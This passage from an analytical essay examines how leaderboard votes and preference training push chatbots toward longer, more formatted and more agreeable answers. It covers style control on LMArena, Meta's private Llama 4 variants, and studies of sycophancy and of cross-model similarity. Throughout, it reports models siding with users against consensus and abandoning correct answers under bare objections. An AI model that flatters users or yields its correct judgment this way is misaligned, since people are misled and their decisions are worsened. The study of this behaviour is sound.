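Each difference is relative to the two responses' total. For length, it is (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B), so 500 tokens against 520 counts as nearly equal, while 20 against 40 counts as a large gap. LMSYS then normalised the differences so that the coefficients could be compared. The fit estimates how much each feature contributes to winning, and the model scores reflect what these features don't explain.

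The coefficient for length was 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If each difference was normalised to have a standard deviation of one, an answer one standard deviation longer than an otherwise equal opponent wins 56% of the time. A model with that advantage in every comparison would gain about 43 points.

When LMSYS left length out of the fit, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, because longer answers also tend to have more lists. Formatting was acting as a proxy for length, much as length can act as a proxy for correctness in a reward model.

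The table gives some of the overall ranks before and after the corrections. Models with overlapping scores can share a rank.

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

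xAI's small model Grok-2-mini dropped twelve places, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus rose six. The top-ranked model stayed first. LMSYS describes Llama 3.1 405B as rising substantially, but its overall rank did not change, and it moved only from fourth to third on a subset of harder prompts.

These corrected ranks still measure substance imperfectly. LMSYS notes that the analysis is observational and that something like a worked explanation can make an answer both longer and better. In that case, style control removes credit the answer deserved. It also doesn't correct for features the operator hasn't measured.

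### Tone, and what comes with it

In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the method to emojis and tone. A Google model sorted answers into five categories, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78%. When the fit included the other features, length still had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.238. A very positive tone had a coefficient of 0.029 and a negative tone −0.043, and emojis had almost no effect.

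The post's examples show that tone is hard to isolate. Its example of a negative answer scolds the user about a riddle and then gets the riddle wrong, so a voter could reject it for its content alone. Its example of a very negative answer responds to a question about when Egypt was transported across the Golden Gate Bridge, and correctly says that this never happened. Correcting a false belief can count as negativity, so the preference for a positive tone may include some preference for agreement.

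Very negative answers still beat merely negative ones 65% of the time. Arena suggests that some users had asked the model to insult them. A single tone coefficient for all prompts will be wrong for such requests, because the user wanted a harsh tone.

Style control seems to have become the default. An August 2025 entry in Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* says the new search leaderboard will use the ordinary Bradley–Terry fit, without style control, because style has different effects there. This implies that other leaderboards were already using style control. In May 2026 Arena began correcting for two more biases in votes that interrupt an ongoing chat with one model. Voters favored the answer on the left, and they favored models from the same company as the one they had been chatting with. According to the *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025), Scale AI's competing leaderboard also controls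 for length and formatting, as well as for how long an answer takes to load.

All these methods correct the ranking but leave the votes unchanged. A developer who uses the votes as preference pairs, as NVIDIA did for part of its reward data, still has to deal with the voters' preference for length.

### Llama 4 and private testing

In early April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on the leaderboard. Users were puzzled because the model they could download did not seem that good. According to the news report *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, Meta had entered a slightly different, experimental version "optimized for conversationality." In a statement reproduced by the software developer Willison (2025), the leaderboard's operator said Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customised for human preference. The operator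 published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, added the public version and promised to tighten its rules. When it later controlled for style and tone, the experimental version and Grok-3 both dropped in rank.

A larger dispute began three weeks after the Llama 4 release, when *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta had tested 27 anonymous variants on Chatbot Arena in a single month before the release. Developers did not have to publish these results, so they could test many variants and release the one that scored highest. This is best-of-N selection applied to whole models, with voters in place of a reward model. It can amplify a feature that voters like even if the developer never trains on the votes.

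Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and the leaderboard's operator also had an interest in the outcome. Both sides made a good point about selection, but they were largely describing different effects.

A lab that tests several variants of a model and reports only the best score benefits partly from luck, because a finite number of votes gives a noisy score and the highest of several noisy scores is usually too high. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues submitted the same 8-billion-parameter model twice under different names. The two copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the confidence intervals overlap, which is true, and that the advantage disappears as fresh votes arrive. It estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. Singh and colleagues' simulation produced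 much larger gains, but these depend on how much they assumed the variants would differ. Their summary is also inconsistent, giving about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another.

The second effect comes from real differences between variants, so fresh votes don't remove it. If the true scores of a developer's variants had a standard deviation of 20 points, the best of 27 would be expected to score about 40 points above the average, and further voting would confirm the lead. Singh and colleagues also submitted two different versions of a 32-billion-parameter model. Both had been strong candidates by the company's internal measures, but they scored 1,097 and 1,059, a gap that is harder to attribute to chance.

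The operator regards this second effect as a benefit. Its reply argues that a substantial gain must come from a better model. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, it calls optimising for millions of people's preferences "a positive thing." That is right if the votes measure quality, but the operator's own coefficients show that votes also depend on length and tone. A developer can therefore win votes by adjusting length and tone without making its answers more accurate.

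### Training on leaderboard data

Testing also gives developers data. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of all data from the site. The operator objected that the study had put open models at 8.8% when the real figure was 40.9%. Much of this disagreement is about definitions, because Singh and colleagues counted fully open-source models (8.9%) separately from models with only their weights public (29.7%). Together these make 38.6%, close to the operator's figure.

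To estimate how much training on Arena data helps, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model three times with different proportions of that data. They compared the resulting models with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a language model judges responses to 500 prompts from the site.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Accuracy on MMLU |
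|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate on Arena-Hard more than doubled, while accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, fell slightly. Singh and colleagues interpret this as a sign of overfitting to the leaderboard. The leaderboard's operator replied that Arena-Hard involves no human votes and doesn't represent the live site. Arena-Hard scores correlate strongly with the site's rankings, but the correlation may not hold for a model trained on this kind of data.

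The gain need not come from surface features either. The model may have become better at the questions visitors ask, since 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. The comparison also includes no answer lengths or formatting counts, which would help distinguish these explanations. MMLU has a fixed set of answers, so it would not detect an improvement in writing or explaining.

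The operator has tightened some rules since then. In September 2025 it began marking the scores of anonymously tested models as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after release, which reduces the effect of luck on scores. Arena's policy of April 30, 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, requires any model listed before its public release to be identical to the version the developer later publishes, which addresses the Llama 4 problem. The policy still allows developers to test several private variants, and the operator still gives them conversation data from those tests to help improve their models. Developers can therefore still select whichever variant voters like best.

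The operator has also added leaderboards that depend less on taste. Agent Arena, launched in June 2026, ranks models partly by what happens during real tasks, such as whether users download the files or have to retry. In October it introduced an Alignment Index, which counts failures such as unauthorised actions and false claims that a task is finished.

### The same voters for every developer

Leaderboard competition can pull developers in one direction even if they share no data, models or staff. Suppose two companies each prepare 20 variants of a model. Within each company, the variants' average answer lengths have a standard deviation of 50 words and a correlation of 0.3 with the leaderboard score. If each company releases its highest-scoring variant, and these quantities follow bell curves, the expected increase in length is

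0.3 × 1.87 × 50 ≈ 28 words

where 1.87 is the expected maximum of 20 draws from a standard bell curve. Both companies' answers become longer by about 28 words, though neither has seen the other's work or set out to write more. If each then builds its next 20 variants around the winner, and the correlation stays the same, the next release adds another 28.

A leaderboard's effect on a company's models depends on how much weight the company gives the leaderboard and which score it uses. The effect may be small if the company relies mainly on its own tests. Choosing models by the style-controlled score should remove most of the pressure toward longer answers, but any habit that voters like and the control doesn't adjust for would still spread under either score.

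## Do models from different developers drift the same way?

Leaderboards give competing developers a reason to change their models in the same direction, but they don't show that the models have changed that way. The claim that models drift the same way has three parts, any of which can be true without the others: models are alike at one date, they have changed in the same direction over time, and preference training is the common cause.

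Suppose two companies' models write answers of 200 and 400 words, and a year later both write 300. They have become alike by moving in opposite directions. If they instead go from 200 and 250 words to 300 and 450, both have drifted towards longer answers, but they are less alike than before.

Even identical preference training may not make models more alike. In the idealised setting, the same reward gap and optimisation strength add the same amount to each model's log-odds of showing a feature. If one model agrees with users 10% of the time and another 50%, adding 2 to the log-odds raises these rates to 45% and 88%, so the difference grows from 40 percentage points to 43. Adding 4 instead raises them to 86% and 98%, so the difference shrinks to 12.

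### How often models side with the user

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested 11 models from seven developers on personal and social questions. They counted how often an answer explicitly affirmed what the user had done, leaving out answers that took no clear position.

On 3,027 requests for advice, the models affirmed users 47% more than people did. The human answers, taken from top-voted Reddit replies and professional columnists, affirmed the user 39% of the time. On 2,000 Reddit posts where other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. On 6,560 statements about harmful or irresponsible actions, they affirmed the action 47% of the time.

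The study later appeared in *Science*. *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites its published average, which is that models affirmed users 49% more often than people did. The preprint gives each model's result on the advice questions as a difference from the human rate of 39%, which suggests that these differences are in percentage points. If so, the models affirmed users in about 86% of those answers.

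The Reddit result is weaker than it looks, because the researchers chose posts where people had ruled against the poster. A model that chose verdicts at random would side with the poster half the time. Separating a lean towards users from poor judgment would also require posts where the community backed the poster. The advice questions are better evidence, since people affirmed the user in only some of those cases. But an average above the human rate doesn't show that the 11 models affirm users at similar rates.

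The preprint also describes two experiments on how people react to such answers. In one, 804 participants read about a conflict and then saw an answer that sided either with the user or with the human consensus. In the other, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Participants who got the sycophantic version rated the quality of its answers about 9% higher, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. They also became more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. According to Wu and colleagues, the published article has three experiments with 2,405 participants, who again preferred the validating assistants and trusted them more.

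Any developer that trains on user approval could therefore face the same pressure towards agreement. However, Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found a limit to this pressure. The study gave 1,500 participants a series of decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Some consulted an ordinary chatbot, which was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's initial leaning. Others consulted a chatbot prompted to be more sycophantic, for which the difference was 59 points. Participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable, and there was weaker evidence that they were less willing to use it again.

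The two results are compatible. Cheng and colleagues compared a chatbot about as affirming as commercial models with a less affirming one, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared a typical chatbot with a more sycophantic one. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that current models may already be close to the level of validation users like best. In that case, training on user approval would move models towards a common level, whether they started above or below it, and the drift would then stop. However, the studies covered different subjects, and people may want more support in a quarrel than in an investment decision.

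### Similar ideas in different words

Most research on similarity between models uses open-ended requests and compares the responses with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with related meanings have embeddings that point in similar directions. Researchers usually report the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when the directions are identical.

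For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests taken from real conversations and sampled 50 answers to each. The average similarity between two models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for random pairs of answers from the whole collection. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o reached 0.81, and their descriptions of a phone case both included the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our."

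That comparison exaggerates the effect because two answers to the same request share a topic even when their ideas differ. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) therefore measured the similarity between pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas. The median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8, the threshold used for convergence. The original study's pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some similarity remains after accounting for the shared topic.

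In the same critique, Schaeffer and colleagues re-examined the original study's best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues had described two clusters of answers, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues found the river in 80.5% of 750 new answers from 15 models, and in 90.2% of a set of answers from the original study, where weaving accounted for 3.3%. The answers were even more concentrated on one idea than the two-cluster description implies, but time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried.

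*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people, which neither of the other two studies did. It used 23 open-weight models, 390 prompts in 13 languages, and about three human answers per prompt. Answers from two models had an average similarity of 0.75, compared with 0.66 for answers from two people. The models' answers were more alike than the people's in 12 languages. In Basque the people's answers were more alike, but some small models gave incoherent answers, which makes them look diverse.

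The models' answers were also about four times as long as the human ones. Davey and colleagues showed that length did not explain the similarity between repeated answers from one model, but they did not repeat that check for answers from different models. In *Same Lesson, Different Story*, Alshaalan, Albaker and colleagues (2026) found that four models wrote very similar stories from proverbs in 15 languages. This is less surprising, since the proverb already supplies the story's lesson.

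To separate meaning from form, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, compared 18 models on 25 measures. They removed instructions about style or format from the prompts and collected at least 30 usable answers per model to each of 279 prompts. For each measure, they calculated

N = (D_random − D_inter) / (D_random − D_intra)

D_intra is the average distance between two answers from one model to the same prompt. D_inter is the distance between answers from different models to the same prompt, and D_random is the distance between answers drawn at random from all prompts and models. N is 1 if different models' answers to a prompt differ only as much as one model's answers do, and 0 if they differ as much as random pairs.

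| Measure | Same model | Different models | Random pair | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall meaning (embedding distance) | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Use of lists | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.70 |
| Length, in characters | 486 | 1,511 | 2,296 | 0.43 |
| Use of bold or italics (markdown emphasis) | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Wording (BLEU, a measure of shared phrases) | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.34 |
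| Use of headers | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| Standard closing | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.10 |

The models were most alike in meaning, and much less alike in length, emphasis, headers and how they ended answers. Lists were the main exception among the formatting habits. These results fit poorly with the idea that preference training pushes all models towards the same surface features.

Part of the contrast comes from the formula. The prompt largely determines what an answer is about, so random pairs differ greatly in meaning and N is high. A habit such as ending with an offer of help may hardly depend on the prompt, and Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that random pairs are a poor reference for such measures. But the raw distances also show clear differences in form. Two answers from different models differed in length about three times as much as two answers from the same model.

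Models that differ greatly today may still have all drifted in the same direction, such as towards bold text or longer answers, but by different amounts. The 25 measures did not include agreement with the user, so these results don't show whether the models are similarly sycophantic.

### Changes between releases

In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) looked for convergence over time in 68 models from 12 providers, released between March 2023 and July 2026. They compared only models from different providers released around the same time. When they asked for unusual uses of everyday objects, the average embedding distance fell from about 0.50 for the earliest group to below 0.40 for the latest. On the same 100 requests that Jiang and colleagues used, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32.

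But this distance can fall even if the models' typical answers stay just as far apart. Scale every embedding to length one, and let μ_A and μ_B be the averages of two models' embeddings for one prompt. If one answer is drawn independently from each model, then

expected distance = 1 − μ_A · μ_B

The more a model's answers vary, the shorter its average vector. If both models' averages have length 0.90 and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8, the expected cosine distance between an answer from one model and an answer from the other is 0.35. If each model's answers then become less varied, so that both averages lengthen to 0.95 without changing direction, the distance falls to 0.28. Patel and colleagues took one answer per prompt from each model, so they could not separate this effect from real convergence.

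Qiu and colleagues measured both kinds of change in 15 open-weight models from five families, with one release per family in each of 2024, 2025 and 2026. Among the measures that changed significantly, answers from the same model became more alike on 17 of 22, and answers from different models became less alike on 14 of 21.

Even the measures of meaning gave conflicting results. Between 2024 and 2026, the distance between models based on whole-answer embeddings fell by 10%, but a distance based on matching individual sentences rose by 9.6%. Annotators' ratings of how similar pairs of answers were in meaning correlated more strongly with the sentence-based measure (0.61) than with the whole-answer embeddings (0.42), so the measure that shows convergence seems to be the less accurate of the two.

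Differences between models in the use of lists fell by 40%, while differences in length grew by 31.5% and differences in closing formulas more than doubled. These figures don't show whether each feature increased or decreased. Models could have become more alike in their use of lists because they all adopted lists, or because the heaviest users cut back. Differences in length could have grown because every model wrote more but some grew faster, or because some models wrote less. The average number of words per release would show which happened.

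More direct evidence on sycophancy over time doesn't show a steady rise. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) compares three generations of Google's Gemini models. Their average sycophancy score rose from 1.43 in generation 2.0 to 1.83 in 2.5, then fell to 1.48 in 3.0. Generations 2.0 and 3.0 did not differ significantly. Even the rise from 2.0 to 2.5 was small by a common standard. When answers from those two generations were compared, the share of comparisons in which the 2.5 answer scored higher was only 19 percentage points larger than the share in which it scored lower.

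Conlon and Schwardmann sent 60 standard opening messages from their experiment to 54 other models from eight companies and found no clear trend towards more sycophancy. This is better evidence about the industry than one company's history, but it doesn't prove that nothing changed. Rises at some companies may have cancelled out falls at others, and opening messages alone don't test how a model behaves when the user argues back.

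A fall in measured sycophancy also isn't always an improvement. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) compares how often models adopted a position when the user endorsed it with how often they adopted it when a source described as reliable endorsed it. Models that followed the user less often also tended to follow the reliable source less often, with a correlation of 0.90 among open-weight models. Some models that look less sycophantic may therefore just be less likely to change their position in general.

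There is little evidence on the phrasing habits of current models. Wu and colleagues reviewed research and public discussion of eight developers' models up to October 1, 2026, but collected no new data. They define a verbal tic as a recurrent expression that has little to do with what the context requires, so a count of stock phrases needs to be compared with suitable human writing. They found few comparable measurements for the newest releases. Users' complaints can't replace such measurements, because nobody knows how many answers without the tic those users saw.

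The review also notes that a model can change without a new name. Xiaomi released MiMo-V2.6-Pro on September 22, 2026, and three days later replaced it with a version that repeats itself less. Programs that requested the model by name got the new version automatically. Anyone comparing developers over time therefore has to record when they collected the answers as well as which model they requested.

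### Before and after preference training

Differences between releases reflect preference training and every other change a developer made. Researchers can make a closer comparison when a model's intermediate versions are public, because they can test the model after each training stage. The first stage produces a base model, which has learned only from large amounts of text. Developers usually then apply supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, followed by preference training.

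Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of models from five lineages. They used multiple-choice questions that each model had answered correctly by itself, and added a wrong suggestion such as "I think the answer is B." They then measured

lead = log P(model's own answer) − log P(suggested answer)

push = lead without the suggestion − lead with it

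The model switches to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the original lead. Suppose a base model gives its own answer a probability of 60% and the suggested one 20%, for a lead of 1.1. A push of 1.5 changes its answer. If later training raises the first probability to 95% and lowers the second to 1%, the lead is 4.6, and a push of 3 does not change the answer. The trained model is more influenced by the suggestion but looks less sycophantic.

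Training after the base stage made models much firmer, multiplying their lead by about two to twenty. But the base models already deferred to claims in the prompt. Every one moved more towards an answer attributed to a professor than towards one from a stranger described as usually wrong. Yao and colleagues compared ten pairs of suggestions in each lineage and dataset, and in 196 of 200 cases the same suggestion was stronger in both the base and released models.

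The results were different when the user objected after the model had answered, saying "Are you sure? I don't think that's right" without giving an argument or alternative. The base models mostly kept their correct answers. Released models gave up more than half of the answers they had held loosely, and most also gave up some they had held firmly. In all four lineages with a base model that could be tested this way, the later versions gave in more readily. This is good evidence that training by different developers moved models in the same direction on this one behaviour.

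The change began before preference training. The Allen Institute's Tülu 3 gave in most often after supervised fine-tuning, and DPO then made it give in less. In the institute's OLMo 2, the rate rose through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and the final stage. DPO can therefore move this behaviour in opposite directions, even in models from the same developer.

That doesn't completely rule out human preferences as a cause. If the example answers for supervised fine-tuning come from an earlier chat model, the new model can pick up effects of that model's preference training by imitating those answers. The measurements also cover only the first letter of each answer from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. A model that reasoned before replying might respond differently to the objection.

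Two of the lineages, Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct and the Allen Institute's Tülu 3, start from the same base model. Both gave a professor's or user's claim in the prompt about as much weight as that base model did, while the other three lineages gave such claims much more weight after training. But when the user objected and named a different answer, Llama 3.1 Instruct changed its answer on nearly all the questions where it had been firmest, while Tülu 3 did so on between a third and three quarters of them, depending on the training stage. The base model seems to matter more for deference to a claim in the prompt, and later training more for giving in to an objection.

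Qiu and colleagues also compared Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 at successive training stages. The embedding distance between the two models' answers fell from 0.25 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.17 after DPO and 0.16 after a final stage with checkable rewards. Their wording also became more similar, but by the end they differed more in their use of headers and in how they opened and closed answers.

This is evidence that preference training makes models more alike in content, but not in all surface habits. The embedding distance may also have fallen because each model's answers became less varied, as in the calculation above. Both models come from the Allen Institute, so overlapping training data or shared methods may have made them more alike, and the comparison doesn't test whether models from different developers converge.

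Reward models that make the same mistakes could push different developers' models in the same direction. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and compared them with scores from six leading reward models. The scores matched the average human rating less closely when people disagreed about an answer or when the answers were of similar quality.

Some of that decline is inevitable, because small errors in the scores reduce the correlation more when answers differ little in quality. More importantly, six reward models can all depart from human ratings in different directions. Showing that they drift in the same direction would require checking whether they score the same answer higher when people are evenly split.

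### Other reasons for models to be alike

Shared pretraining text is the best explanation for similarities already present in base models, such as the greater weight they give to a professor. It could also account for some of the shared metaphors and advertising phrases, because different companies' models were trained on much of the same web text. But it doesn't explain why the models that Yao and colleagues tested gave in to objections much more often after the base stage.

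Developers also train on the outputs of each other's models. NVIDIA, for example, used GLM-5 to write chat data, and the earlier imitation experiments showed that a trait can survive many cycles of such copying. Jiang and colleagues mention contamination by model-written text as a possible cause of the similarity they found, but they did not test it. Simple copying should spread openings and closings along with ideas, yet Qiu and colleagues measured large differences in these habits. The differences don't rule out copying, however, because a developer can change the habits later.

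Shared preference data could also make models drift the same way, since other companies can use the same public LMArena votes as NVIDIA. Developers might hire the same rating contractors too, but it is hard to tell from outside how much their workforces overlap.

Models from different developers may drift the same way even without shared raters or datasets. Raters in Chatbot Arena and PRISM leaned towards longer answers to almost the same degree, despite different participants and prompts. If people generally lean slightly towards longer answers, companies that hire separate raters will still collect similar labels. This common taste is the version of the claim that most directly concerns preference training, and its effect is easy to confuse with that of a shared dataset.

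Developers may also use leaderboards to choose between variants of a model, and all these causes can operate at once. NVIDIA's model, for example, drew on both another developer's answers and leaderboard votes. If a model like this resembles its competitors, we can't tell from its final answers alone which connection was responsible.

### A comparison that would separate the causes

Researchers could test the explanations by training small models in a factorial design, which varies each possible cause independently. They would need two base models trained on different text. At least one would be trained only on text from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, because that text contains few chatbot answers. For supervised fine-tuning, they would use two sets of example answers, one written by people and the other by another developer's chat model.

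Next, two separate groups of raters would judge the same pairs of answers. Each training run would use the first group's labels, the second group's labels or random labels. The random labels would control for changes caused by the training procedure rather than by anyone's preferences. With two base models, two sets of examples, three sets of labels and three random seeds, the experiment would take 36 preference-training runs.

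For each run, the researchers would record changes in length, lists, emphasis, hedging and agreement with false beliefs. They could measure changes in length as ratios and changes in yes-or-no features as differences in log-odds, so that they can compare models with different starting points. To test the effect of leaderboards, they could have visitors vote on several finished variants from each condition, then compare the winners with the average variant.

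| Main cause | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Shared pretraining text | Models from one base model stay alike under different labels, and models from the other base model differ from them |
| Training on other models' outputs | Models become alike after imitating the chat model's answers, before preference training |
| Shared raters | Models drift alike when they use the same group's labels, but not when they use different groups' labels |
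| Common human taste | Both groups' labels produce similar drift from every starting point, and random labels do not |
| Shared leaderboard | Winning variants differ from the average variant in the same way in every condition |

Several of these results could appear together, and the design would then show how much each cause contributes to each feature. For instance, giving in to objections might depend mostly on the example answers, while length might depend on the raters.

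The experiment would show what can make models drift alike, but not what caused it at commercial developers. To find that out, researchers would have to give the same prompts to dated versions of each company's models and publish the average response length and rate of agreement for every version. They would also need to know when each company changed its example answers, raters or reward model, and whether the changes in behaviour followed.
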